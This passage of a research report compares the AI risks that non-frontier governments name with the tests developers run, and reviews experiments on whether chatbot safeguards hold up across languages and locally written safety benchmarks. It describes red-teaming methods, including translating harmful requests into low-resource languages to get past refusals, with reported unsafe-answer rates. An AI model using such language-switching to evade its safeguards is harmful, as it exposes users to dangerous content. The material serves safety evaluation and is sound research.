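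There is good reason to expect governments and citizens to differ on surveillance and censorship, because the government itself may be the threat. Segun and colleagues report that activists in Zimbabwe fear the state will use facial-recognition cameras in Bulawayo to watch its critics. Activists in Uganda have raised similar concerns about police cameras, which the police credit with helping to arrest more than 836 suspects. In Nigeria, the government sought access to Twitter's systems in 2022 to delete posts it considered inappropriate or hostile.

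Iluobe and Selvan count surveillance as a proximate risk, but it is not among the risks they found governments mostly name. Officials who buy surveillance systems are unlikely to list them as a hazard. Anyone who collects national priorities only from ministries will tend to miss this harm, and probably others that fall on minorities or the political opposition. Courts, journalists, trade unions and speakers of minority languages would give a different list, though none of them can claim to speak for a whole country either.

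### Why catastrophic risks get so little attention

Governments may say almost nothing about catastrophe because they have set sensible priorities. A ministry with a handful of AI specialists can draft a data-protection law or prepare for deepfakes before an election, but it can't stop a company in California from training a model. Everyday harms also have identifiable victims and fit existing laws, as Iluobe and Selvan point out, while structural risks are diffuse and hard to turn into policy. And the argument from shared hazards implies that a poorer country can leave tests for biological weapons to better-equipped institutes abroad.

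Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this explanation but object to treating safety as a luxury for later, because disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already happening. Their objection is strong against governments that neglect safety in general, but weaker against a government that acts on deepfakes now and leaves engineered pathogens to others. That division of labour is reasonable as long as the others do work on pathogens.

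The rival explanation is that many governments lack the information or staff to judge the danger. High-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures from the World Bank's *World Development Report* that a UN envoy cited before the Bridgetown summit. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. Officials who have never had a briefing on loss of control can't have weighed it and decided to rank it below other risks. Iluobe and Selvan add that large technology companies, which have products to sell, influence which issues governments treat as priorities.

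Individual countries fit the two explanations differently. Shettima knew of the alarm and rejected it, and Nigeria's strategy has its own scheme for classifying risks, so ignorance is a poor explanation there. India named loss of control in its guidelines but still uses its speeches to defend national models. Lack of capacity is the more natural explanation for a low-income state with no AI strategy or incident team. Morocco is cautious about advanced AI despite strong pressure to develop.

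How governments respond to new information should help distinguish the two explanations. If lack of information was the obstacle, briefings and visible incidents should lead more governments to raise catastrophic risks. The jump from five to 128 delegations is only weak evidence for this, because it counts every mention of AI, including requests for investment, and because the incidents of 2026 also gave well-informed governments a reason to change their priorities. A fairer test would be to brief officials from randomly chosen countries on frontier risks, then compare their later statements with those of countries still waiting for the briefing.

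Until someone runs such a test, a hazard's absence from a national list is poor evidence that the country doesn't care about it. Listing a hazard is better evidence of concern, especially when officials have spent money or political capital on it, as Indonesia did when it blocked a popular chatbot.

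## Stated priorities set beside actual tests

Release rules cover more of what non-frontier governments say they fear than critics often suggest. Cyberattacks, loss of control and disinformation appear both in official statements and in the developers' thresholds. The clearest mismatches concern biological weapons and dependence on foreign providers. Every leading developer tests for biological weapons, but none of the ten governments and regional bodies sampled earlier is on record naming them. Several of the ten complain of depending on foreign providers, a problem that testing a model cannot resolve.

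### Coding rules and results

A state or body counts as naming a risk if its strategy, its guidelines or a leader's speech refers to that risk specifically. India's reference to "malicious use" and Morocco's warnings about advanced AI are too general to count. Agreeing with an interviewer's question does count, which affects how Barbados is classified. Worries about deepfakes or manipulation count as election disinformation even if the speaker didn't mention an election.

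Most of the counts are ranges. The lower number includes only those individually on record as naming the risk. Iluobe and Selvan found that African governments mostly name disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, but reported this for the group as a whole. For these five risks, the upper number therefore adds Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and the African Union wherever the lower number leaves them out. For dependence, the upper number adds states that complained of being shut out of AI or defended their right to build their own models.

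Each risk gets the highest class that any test of it reaches:

- **Gates release:** a leading developer's own rules set a threshold for the risk.
- **Developer-reported:** a developer has published a relevant test, but no release threshold depends on it.
- **Outsiders only:** institutes or researchers test for it.
- **None found:** no test of a model measures it.

The table leaves out China's compulsory test, which applies only to services for the Chinese public. Including it would move bias into the top class, at least for the groups Chinese regulators are concerned about.

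| Risk | Named by (of 10) | Highest class of test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0 | Gates release | Published tests are mostly in English |
| Cyberattack | 1 to 5 | Gates release | Thresholds concern large or advanced attacks |
| Loss of control | 3 | Gates release | Some methods are still exploratory |
| Election disinformation | 2 to 6 | Gates release | Tests use simulated campaigns |
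| Privacy | 1 to 5 | Developer-reported | Reports give little detail |
| Unsafe medical advice | 0 | Developer-reported | Exam questions, not advice to patients |
| Fraud | 1 | Outsiders only | No pass mark |
| Bias against local groups | 2 to 6 | Outsiders only | Few groups covered |
| Job loss | 1 to 4 | None found | Depends on employers and policy |
| Dependence on foreign providers | 2 to 6 | None found | Depends on ownership and contracts |

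Under these rules, the fraud row has a count of 1. ASEAN's guidance names fraud and impersonation, but fraud is not among the five risks that African governments mostly name, and no other state in the sample refers to it specifically. The count almost certainly understates the concern. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a joint exercise in 2025, and a small public body is unlikely to work on a harm it thinks trivial.

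Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a release threshold for fraud. General scores for refusing harmful requests don't count as fraud tests here, because they mix many subjects. A looser rule might move fraud up to "developer-reported", but fraud results still wouldn't decide whether a model is released. The British institute and several research groups have tested fraud directly, so the row is marked "outsiders only".

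Two other rows could have been classified either way. Privacy counts as developer-reported, but when Reuel and colleagues scored the reports for detail on a scale from 0 to 3, Google's averaged 1.27, OpenAI's 0.47 and Anthropic's 0.11. Medical advice counts because Microsoft has reported results on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, though a model can pass an exam and still recommend the wrong dose to a parent.

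The four risks that gate release have lower counts of 0, 1, 3 and 2. The four testable risks that don't gate release have lower counts of 1, 0, 1 and 2. In this small sample, release rules do not systematically favour the risks that governments ignore. The counts are rough, and a single new speech could change several of them. They also give Barbados and India equal weight.

The choice of rows also affects the scores. Indonesia blocked a chatbot over sexual images made without consent, but it scores zero throughout because none of the ten rows covers that harm. No row covers Pakistan's fears about AI in war either.

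Some rows overlap, and the same word can refer to different dangers. An official who lists cybersecurity may be thinking of the theft of tax records, which a model far below OpenAI's Critical level for hacking might help a criminal carry out.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Every testable risk in the table has at least one test somewhere, but some rows include narrower risks that could be tested and are not. For instance, a bias test built on American stereotypes can miss caste prejudice, a gap that outsiders have partly filled. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a proposed risk database for India, cites DECASTE, a test that showed language models reproduce caste stereotypes. *ASTRA* also notes that many Indians use initials to hide a surname that would reveal their caste. A privacy test that looks only for leaked names and addresses would miss a model that infers someone's caste.

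Developers test for other risks, such as fraud, privacy and medical advice, but the results don't affect whether they release the model. This can be reasonable, since a developer that held back every model that gave a biased answer would never release one. But if no bad result could change a decision, the test only serves to keep a record.

Testing a model cannot establish whether it will cause job loss or dependence. Testers can measure how well a model does an accountant's tasks, but whether accountants then lose their jobs depends on what employers do with the savings, how demand changes and what the law allows. Dependence has even less to do with the model's behaviour, because it comes from who owns the model and the terms on which a government can use it.

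Aggarwal and colleagues offer a practical rule that a risk is a safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it, so they leave disruption of the job market out of their database. The rule should also require the new version to keep what people want the model for. Otherwise job disruption would count, because a developer could protect accountants by releasing a version that is bad at accounting. Aggarwal and colleagues also want Indian risk lists to track reliance on foreign suppliers. A new version from the same supplier would not reduce that reliance, but a national risk list can sensibly include risks that a test suite can't cover.

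Reuel and colleagues drew a similar boundary when they counted tests of social impact. They included properties of the model itself, such as biased associations, and left out effects on society, such as inequality and the concentration of authority. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a mostly Chinese group of experts, recommends testing before release where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and sustained monitoring where effects build up slowly, as they do in employment and education.

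Therefore, only the untested risks and the tests without consequences are gaps in evaluation. Testers could supply the missing evidence on untested risks, and developers or regulators could act on the test results that already exist. Better model tests would not answer the main question about job loss or dependence. A government worried about those risks needs labour statistics, competition law and contracts that let it change supplier. Counting job loss and dependence as evaluation gaps would make the testers look worse than they are and could lead a small ministry to choose the wrong remedy.

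Developers test for biological weapons risks, although no government in the sample has named them. This mismatch runs in the opposite direction, so it is not a gap in evaluation.

### Earlier attempts to match rules with tests

Researchers have made similar comparisons before, but based them on the rules of the frontier powers. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) drew its list of risks from eight government policies, all from the European Union, the United States or China, and 16 company policies. The researchers read every line without help from language models and grouped 314 specific risks into 45 broader categories.

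The results already showed local influence. Only two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, had policies that covered the category of fraudulent schemes. No company's policy covered the disempowerment of workers, although the American executive order then in force did. The study compared what companies forbid their customers to do, so it left out responsible scaling policies and similar documents. Its results therefore don't show which risks lead companies to hold back a release.

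*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) checked three leading safety benchmarks against the 45 categories. HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier benchmarks, 32. All three missed automated decision-making, deterring people from voting, and sexual images made without consent. Indonesia later blocked Grok over such images, so the leading public tests had missed a harm that mattered to a non-frontier state, even though it appeared in the frontier powers' own rules and policies.

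The new benchmark had 5,694 prompts covering all 314 risks, or about 18 for each. One prompt gave the model a customer's finances and asked it to decide on a loan. Most of the 22 models made the decision without warning against using it in a real case. Refusal rates ranged from 15% to 89% across the models. These are old models, and refusal is a crude measure of safety, since a good answer to a medical question may be careful advice. The lasting contribution is the method of starting from the rules and then looking for tests.

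In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice. Experts first labelled 597 questions by hand. The team then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the AI model that agreed most closely with the experts, to label the rest. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 out of 1 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

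Some 104,640 questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 56,249 tested for bias. Only 31 concerned hacking, and 17 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or automate AI research.

Much of this follows from the choice of benchmarks. Two of the six, a general knowledge exam called MMLU and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, supplied 89% of the questions. The team's review showed that OpenAI and Anthropic used specialist biosecurity tests from SecureBio, which were not among the six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues argue that they chose the benchmarks developers cite most often in public, and that confidential tests can't serve public accountability. That is a fair defence of the sample, but it doesn't support their suggestion that developers are "flying blind" on dangerous abilities.

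They also report that 88.2% of the questions bear on manipulation, which is misleading because they treat made-up facts and bias as components of manipulation. Most of the questions about made-up facts came from MMLU, where any wrong answer could count, but getting a chemistry question wrong is not manipulation. Only 642 questions tested persuasion or deception directly.

The European code is also an incomplete guide to what other countries need. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a risk beyond the four compulsory hazards counts as systemic only if, among other things, it has a significant impact on the EU market. A harm confined to Kenya, however serious, would not meet that condition.

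*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses an even larger exercise, which scored more than 1,000 AI laws and other documents on how fully they discuss 24 categories of risk. The scores measure what officials write about, and legislation can discuss a risk at length without anyone testing for it.

### Everyday harms, catastrophic harms and the layer of testing

Prandi and colleagues concluded that testing neglects catastrophes. The following month, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) found almost the reverse in OpenAI's release rules. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* compared the company's April 2025 framework with the same 24 categories. The framework prioritized evaluating risks in three of them, which covered risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and dangerous capabilities. The other 21 included fraud, disinformation,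 bias, privacy and declining job quality.

The count of three in 24 exaggerates the gap, because the categories differ greatly in size and severity, and a single one contains cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. One of the other 21 is the welfare of AI systems, which few people would expect to hold back a release. OpenAI has since added manipulation to its governance framework. Still, the overall pattern is clear, and the thresholds at Anthropic and Google fit it. NVIDIA is a partial exception. Its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists large-scale discrimination beside hacking and weapons as a possible systemic risk.

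So release-gating tests lean heavily towards catastrophe. Among public benchmarks, the general ones that developers cite most lean towards everyday harms, but HarmBench concentrated on catastrophic risks as early as 2024. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, found enough public material to test 18 models on all four of the European code's hazards, using 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks. They chose these benchmarks to fit the four hazards, so although the collection shows that such tests exist, it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

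The fact that a test exists is little evidence of how much harm it could prevent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 public safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 tested only for known risks defined in advance, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. The paper suggests estimating the rate of unsafe answers by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often users make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful ones, but hateful requests were also more common, so their estimated rate of unsafe answers was about seven times higher, at 7 in 100,000 requests compared with 1. How often people make each kind of request probably varies by country, so the same refusal scores could imply different priorities in Brazil and Pakistan.

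The governments' worries, the release rules and the public benchmarks overlap most on manipulation. Models also did badly on it. Seven of the nine developers on the dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues built, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, got their lowest score for manipulation. These scores are less reliable than the others because of how the team rewrote the questions to stop models relying on memory. A human checker found that only two-thirds of the rewritten manipulation questions kept the original harm, compared with 92% for cyberattacks.

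## Experiments on whether safety results carry over to other languages

Experiments suggest that leading commercial models now handle simple harmful requests about as well in most other languages tested as in English, and that some models are less safe in English than in other languages. Smaller open models, which anyone can download and run, often do worse outside English. Some of the largest reported drops in safety are in African languages, where it is also hard to measure.

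### The basic design and what can distort it

Researchers start with a list of harmful requests, usually in English, and translate it. They send every version to the same model, mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and compare the share of unsafe answers across languages. Keeping the requests and the model the same is meant to isolate the effect of language, but differences can also come from the translation, the grader or the model's poor command of the language.

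Even MultiJail, a widely used set of 315 requests in ten languages, contains bad translations. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), native speakers rated 945 MultiJail translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. One translation turned a phrase about stealing a car into one about warming it up, so a safe answer to it doesn't show how a model would handle the original request.

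AI graders also make more mistakes outside English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 AI graders with human markers and found that 13 agreed less with the humans on Korean translations than on the English originals. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a standard grader recorded low refusal rates for harmful requests in most of ten African languages. The project's own grader recorded higher rates, perhaps partly because it could read long texts in full. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compared open models in English and Somali, guarded against grading errors by having a native speaker check a sample of the labels.

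A model may also seem safe in a language because it barely understands it. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o Mini's rate of unsafe answers rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. The rate for Aya 101 fell by 35 percentage points, but that model scored only 0.28 out of 1 for comprehension in Yoruba. A later version that understood Yoruba better could give more harmful answers even if nobody had weakened its safeguards.

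### Gaikwad's laptop experiment

Gaikwad ran the experiment mentioned earlier on a laptop in about two hours, using Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model from Meta. Gaikwad drew 100 requests at random from the public benchmark HarmBench, translated them into five languages with a translation program, and had a small AI classifier label the answers. The results leave out 25 requests about copyright because they tested the model's ability more than its safety. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones.

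That left 50 standard requests and 25 contextual ones, which come with a passage of background text. The counts of unsafe answers were:

| Language | Standard (of 50) | Contextual (of 25) | All (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

All 35 unsafe answers were among the 375 responses to non-English prompts. Gaikwad used Fisher's exact test to check whether this could be chance. If language made no difference, the 35 unsafe answers would be spread at random across all 450 responses. The probability that all 35 would be responses to non-English prompts is then C(375, 35) / C(450, 35), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is 0.0013, or about 1 in 780.

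The test treats the 375 answers as independent, but each request appears in five languages, so one awkward request could produce five unsafe answers. Comparing English with one other language at a time avoids this problem. Eight requests drew an unsafe answer in Swahili but a safe one in English, and no request did the reverse. If language made no difference, the chance of all eight going that way would be 1 in 256. For Tagalog, with five such requests, the chance is 1 in 32, which is weaker evidence.

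The size of the gap is much less certain. Gaikwad gives 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates that fit the counts reasonably well. For contextual requests in Yoruba, the measured rate is 24% and the interval runs from 11.5% to 43.4%. In English, the measured rate on those 25 requests is zero, but the interval extends to 13.3%. The experiment therefore can't rank the five languages.

No Yoruba speaker checked the six contextual answers that the classifier labelled unsafe. Gaikwad checked the translations by keeping only requests on which two translation programs broadly agreed, and no language's rate changed by more than 2.4 points. There was no similar check on the classifier. The true rates could be higher or lower than those reported. Gaikwad suggests treating the reported rates as a lower bound because machine translation loses slang and local references, but a classifier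 that wrongly flags text in an unfamiliar language would inflate them.

Other experiments on the same model gave very different results. Lee and colleagues found it 17.4 points less safe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than in languages with plenty of data. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* reports that its unsafe rate was 23 points lower in Yoruba than in English, and attributes this to poor comprehension. The English rate must therefore have been at least 23%, whereas Gaikwad found no unsafe answers in English. The requests or the grading must have differed a great deal, so a gap measured with one list of requests and one grader is a poor guide to the gap that a different list and grader would find.

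### Larger tests of commercial models

Zhang and colleagues sent the MultiJail requests to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek at various randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. A model can refuse a request once and comply the next time, so they sent each request ten times in each configuration and collected 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and its grades matched those of two human markers on 93% to 97% of a sample of 300.

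OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English. These were all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

Poor comprehension doesn't explain the Grok result. A check found signs of it in only 2.2% of answers, and after correcting for these, English was still 6 to 9 points worse than the low-resource languages. The pattern also appeared on XSafety, a separate set of requests, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. But the configurations that did worst in English on XSafety included eight more from OpenAI and eight fewer from Grok than on the first set, so the choice of requests affects which models look worse in English.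 Zhang and colleagues have no explanation of the mechanism.

### Why safeguards weaken outside English

A likely root cause is that developers do little safety training in other languages, as the Frontier Model Forum reported. That doesn't explain why one request fails in Javanese and another does not. To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from exam scoring called item response theory. An exam board uses it to tell a weak student from a hard question. Here the model is the student, the request is the question, and a safe answer earns the mark:

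P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

In this formula, θ is the model's general safety and δ adjusts it for one language. β is the difficulty of the request in English, γ is the added difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the extra difficulty of this request in this language. α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. If α is 1 and the safety terms exceed the difficulty terms by 2, the model answers safely 88% of the time. Adding a τ of 1 lowers this to 73%.

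The term τ measures difficulty with a translated request that the model's general safety and the language's overall effect don't explain. After allowing for the language's overall effect, 44% of the requests compared were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share was between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Requests about theft and weapons had large gaps more often than requests about abstract subjects such as discrimination.

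Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. It mattered more among the 50 largest gaps, six of which came from severe mistranslations. Disagreement between graders explained little. Native speakers reviewed 30 requests with perfect translations and very large gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some of the 12 referred to American institutions such as the FBI, while others sounded less threatening in the new language. The sample is too small to show how common such mismatches are.

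*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) looks for the cause of these failures by testing whether open models' internal activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones in 23 languages. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most languages scored above 0.85, including several in which the models seldom refused harmful requests. The models apparently still detected the harm, but the signal was weaker in low-resource languages and often didn't lead to a refusal. If larger models work the same way, developers may need to focus more on strengthening the link between detection and refusal than on teaching models what is harmful in each language.

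Answers in low-resource languages also varied more when Zhang and colleagues repeated the same request. A tester who asks only once may therefore miss a failure that a user would find by asking again.

### Is the gap closing?

The best-known early experiments found that safeguards worked less well in low-resource languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful requests into these languages raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Deng and colleagues, who created MultiJail, reported in 2024 that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones.

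Lee and colleagues later repeated the MultiJail test on 13 newer models. They compared Bengali, Swahili and Javanese with English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The overall rate of unsafe answers was 24.5% in the first group and 22.2% in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. The average conceals large differences between models, as these examples show:

| Model | Extra unsafe answers in the low-resource languages (percentage points) |
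|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |

The broad pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures. Lee and colleagues write that all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within one point of zero, but their figure for Gemini is outside that range. They also mark a gap of 1.5 points for one model as statistically significant, but not Llama's gap of 17.4 points. MultiJail has been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on its requests.

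*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) supports the pattern with different requests. It compares 14 models on 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores in English and overall, which is good news, but the test was too easy to reveal any remaining gap between languages in those two models. Among the other 12, the average score was 0.03 lower on the full set than on English alone. That slightly understates the gap between English and the other languages, because a quarter of the full set is English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, which implies about 0.49 in the other three languages.

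Developers and governments have also reported small gaps between languages. Anthropic found minimal differences among the seven languages in its harmful-request tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, though none of the seven is a low-resource language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), from a joint exercise by government institutes, describes safeguards as slightly weaker in languages other than English, to a degree that depends on the type of harm.

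*LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, reports that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those languages. A model that doesn't refuse may reply with nonsense rather than a harmful answer, but a drop that large warrants further study. MultiJail includes only one language native to sub-Saharan Africa, Swahili, so a model could do well on it and still fail in Yoruba or Hausa.

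Safety filters also appear to have improved, and the developers of one report that it covers 119 languages. But according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, the multilingual data behind such filters relies heavily on machine translation from English, and independent tests still find weaknesses, such as in handling hate speech in Tagalog.

The safety gap between languages has probably narrowed a great deal for leading commercial models and common kinds of request. It persists in some smaller open models, and these may matter more to a clinic or government office that can't afford the best commercial service. There is too little evidence on recent frontier models to tell whether the gap has narrowed for many African languages.

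### Refusals and dangerous abilities

Most of these experiments measure whether a model agrees to help with something harmful, but they provide less evidence about how much its help would achieve. Lee and colleagues come closer to measuring this by grading the content of the answers. Scale AI, an American data company, and South Korea's AI safety institute built their test, which has 1,235 tasks in English and Korean. Of these, 389 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Graders mark each answer against up to seven questions about harmful detail. More dangerous details count for more in the final score, which runs from 0 to 100.

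Across 14 models, switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average and by 7.9 points for weapons. This is the opposite of what the early studies would predict. One reason is that the testers had refined many of the requests against American models, and the wording became less effective when translated.

When the team replaced these with plain requests of one or two sentences, the average difference between languages fell to about one point. The five closed commercial models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while the five international open models complied 6.0 points more often. Some of the caution in Korean also applied to harmless requests, which some models refused up to twice as often as in English.

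These results are mildly reassuring about weapons requests to the closed models, at least in Korean. But there is far more training data in Korean than in Hausa or Javanese, and the graders were less accurate on weapons than on any other subject. A detailed answer also doesn't prove that its reader could carry out the plan. Measuring uplift would take an experiment in which people work in each language with and without the model, and neither Zhang's team nor Lee's ran one.

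Weak skills in some languages may still limit the danger a model poses. A model that agrees to a criminal's request in Yoruba but writes a confused answer gives little help. That protection will fade as models improve, so testers need to measure both ability and refusal for each new model.

### What a language gap says about the choice of hazards

These experiments use the same list of requests in every language, so a gap in safety results between languages does not by itself show that testers chose the wrong hazards. A developer could close the gap with more training and testing in the languages with weaker results, without changing the list.

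A model with no safety gap between languages could still miss important hazards. If it refuses every request about American social security numbers in perfect Bengali, that is little evidence of how it would handle mobile-money fraud in Bangladesh. The test requests can also be flawed in English. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 MultiJail requests, it rated 45 of them harmless or mostly harmless, including one from someone trying to prevent credit-card fraud. Consistently refusing such a request in ten languages doesn't make a model safer.

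Lee and colleagues separated the effect of language from that of setting by moving some of the requests from American to Korean settings while keeping them in English. The harm score fell for all 14 models. But the researchers still adapted these requests from an existing list by replacing American people and institutions with Korean equivalents, so the test could not reveal a danger that has no American counterpart.

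## Safety tests written from local knowledge

Finding a danger with no American counterpart requires a test that doesn't start from an American list of dangers. Researchers and officials in Africa, Asia and the Middle East have begun to write such tests. They have found biased and harmful answers that a translated test would probably miss, though most of these fall into familiar categories such as stereotypes and bad medical advice.

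### Translating, adapting and writing a test

Suppose an American bias test describes a laptop stolen from an office in Chicago. A cleaner and a lawyer were both in the building, and the model is asked who took it. There is no evidence against either of them, so the right answer is that nobody can tell.

Translating this question into Hindi without changing anything else tests whether the model's answers show the same prejudice about cleaners in that language.

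A tester who adapts the question also moves the office to Delhi and gives both people Indian names. The names may now hint at religion or caste, but the question is still about a theft.

An Indian writing from experience might ask the model to draft rules for the lifts in a block of flats, rather than ask about theft. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes workshops in which one example of prejudice in India was the idea that household help should not use the lifts in residential buildings. If a model added such a ban without being asked, it would show a bias that the laptop question could not reveal.

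Some tests combine adapted questions with ones written locally. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of open models built for Arabic, describes a benchmark with about 5,800 questions. About 2,700 came from a Chinese dataset. Native speakers translated these into English and then Arabic, and replaced names such as "Haoran" with "Omar". Another 22 native Arabic speakers wrote the remaining 3,100 or so questions, which cover risks specific to the Arab world.

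Benchmarks designed by local researchers don't always contain local content. Adan and colleagues found that Uhura, designed by an African research community, uses tests translated from English. AfroBench covers 64 African languages, but many of its tasks are adapted from English. A model may score low on an adapted task because the task fits the new setting badly, rather than because the model is weak.

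### African experts and the UbuntuGuard benchmark

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) draws on the work of 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, including health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers. Google's Amplify Initiative had already collected 8,091 questions from them in seven languages, and the team used some of the English ones. In one question, an expert mentions a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them, and asks whether the country needs an awareness campaign.

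The team turned the questions into a test in four steps:

1. GPT-5 received each question with its subject and country, and wrote five to eight rules for how an AI assistant should respond.
2. Two open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3 235B, wrote conversations in which the assistant either followed the rules or broke at least one.
3. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into African languages.
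4. An automated check scored the translations. Four native speakers, one each for Swahili, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, reviewed 20 examples apiece to help set the pass mark.

The check removed about three-quarters of the Igbo test items and all the items in Tumbuka, a language spoken in Malawi. That left 2,307 items in ten languages. The experts supplied the subjects, but AI models wrote almost all the text.

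The models being tested had to read each conversation and decide whether the assistant had broken the rules. Eight of the 15 were guardian models, which are filters that watch for unsafe content, and seven were general-purpose open models. The team scored them with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged conversations that really contain a violation) and recall R (the share of violations that the model flags):

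F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A filter that catches 90% of violations but is right only half the time it raises a flag gets 64 out of 100. These are some of the results:

| Model | All in English | Only the conversation translated | Rules and conversation translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (filter) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
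| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (filter) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| PolyGuard (filter) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (filter) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that English tests overstate safety in other languages, and the table supports this. The English items cover the same African subjects, and the best models scored 98 on them, so the drop seems to come from the languages or the translations rather than the unfamiliar setting. Eleven of the 15 models did worse when the rules were translated as well as the conversation, so it may be safer for anyone running such a filter to leave the rules in English.

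UbuntuGuard gives less evidence about whether the experts found new harms. The top-scoring models were given rules that described what to look for. Llama Guard 3 instead relies on a fixed list of harms, and its score of 50 in English suggests that many violations fall outside that list. Some of these violations may be minor, since an assistant can break one of GPT-5's rules without hurting anyone.

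### Stereotypes in nine Asian countries

The Frontier Model Forum says that over 350 participants from nine Asian countries drew out more than 1,000 stereotypes in Singapore's red-teaming challenge. IMDA, a Singaporean government agency, ran the challenge in two parts with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology met in Singapore and obtained 1,335 answers that annotators accepted as biased. Another 308 people took part online in December and obtained 1,887 such answers. These two figures count successful attempts, so the number of different stereotypes is probably much smaller.

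The participants tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and had to behave like ordinary users. One participant asked a model for a conversation between three Singaporean men in prison for gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif, which Singaporeans would read as Chinese, Indian and Malay names. The tester flagged the answer for repeating local stereotypes about each group's vices, which a foreign tester might well have missed.

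However, a single answer like this is weak evidence of bias. If a model picks one name from each group, there are six ways to match the names to the crimes, so a random match would produce the stereotype one time in six. Testers would need to repeat the prompt many times to see whether the stereotype appears more often than that.

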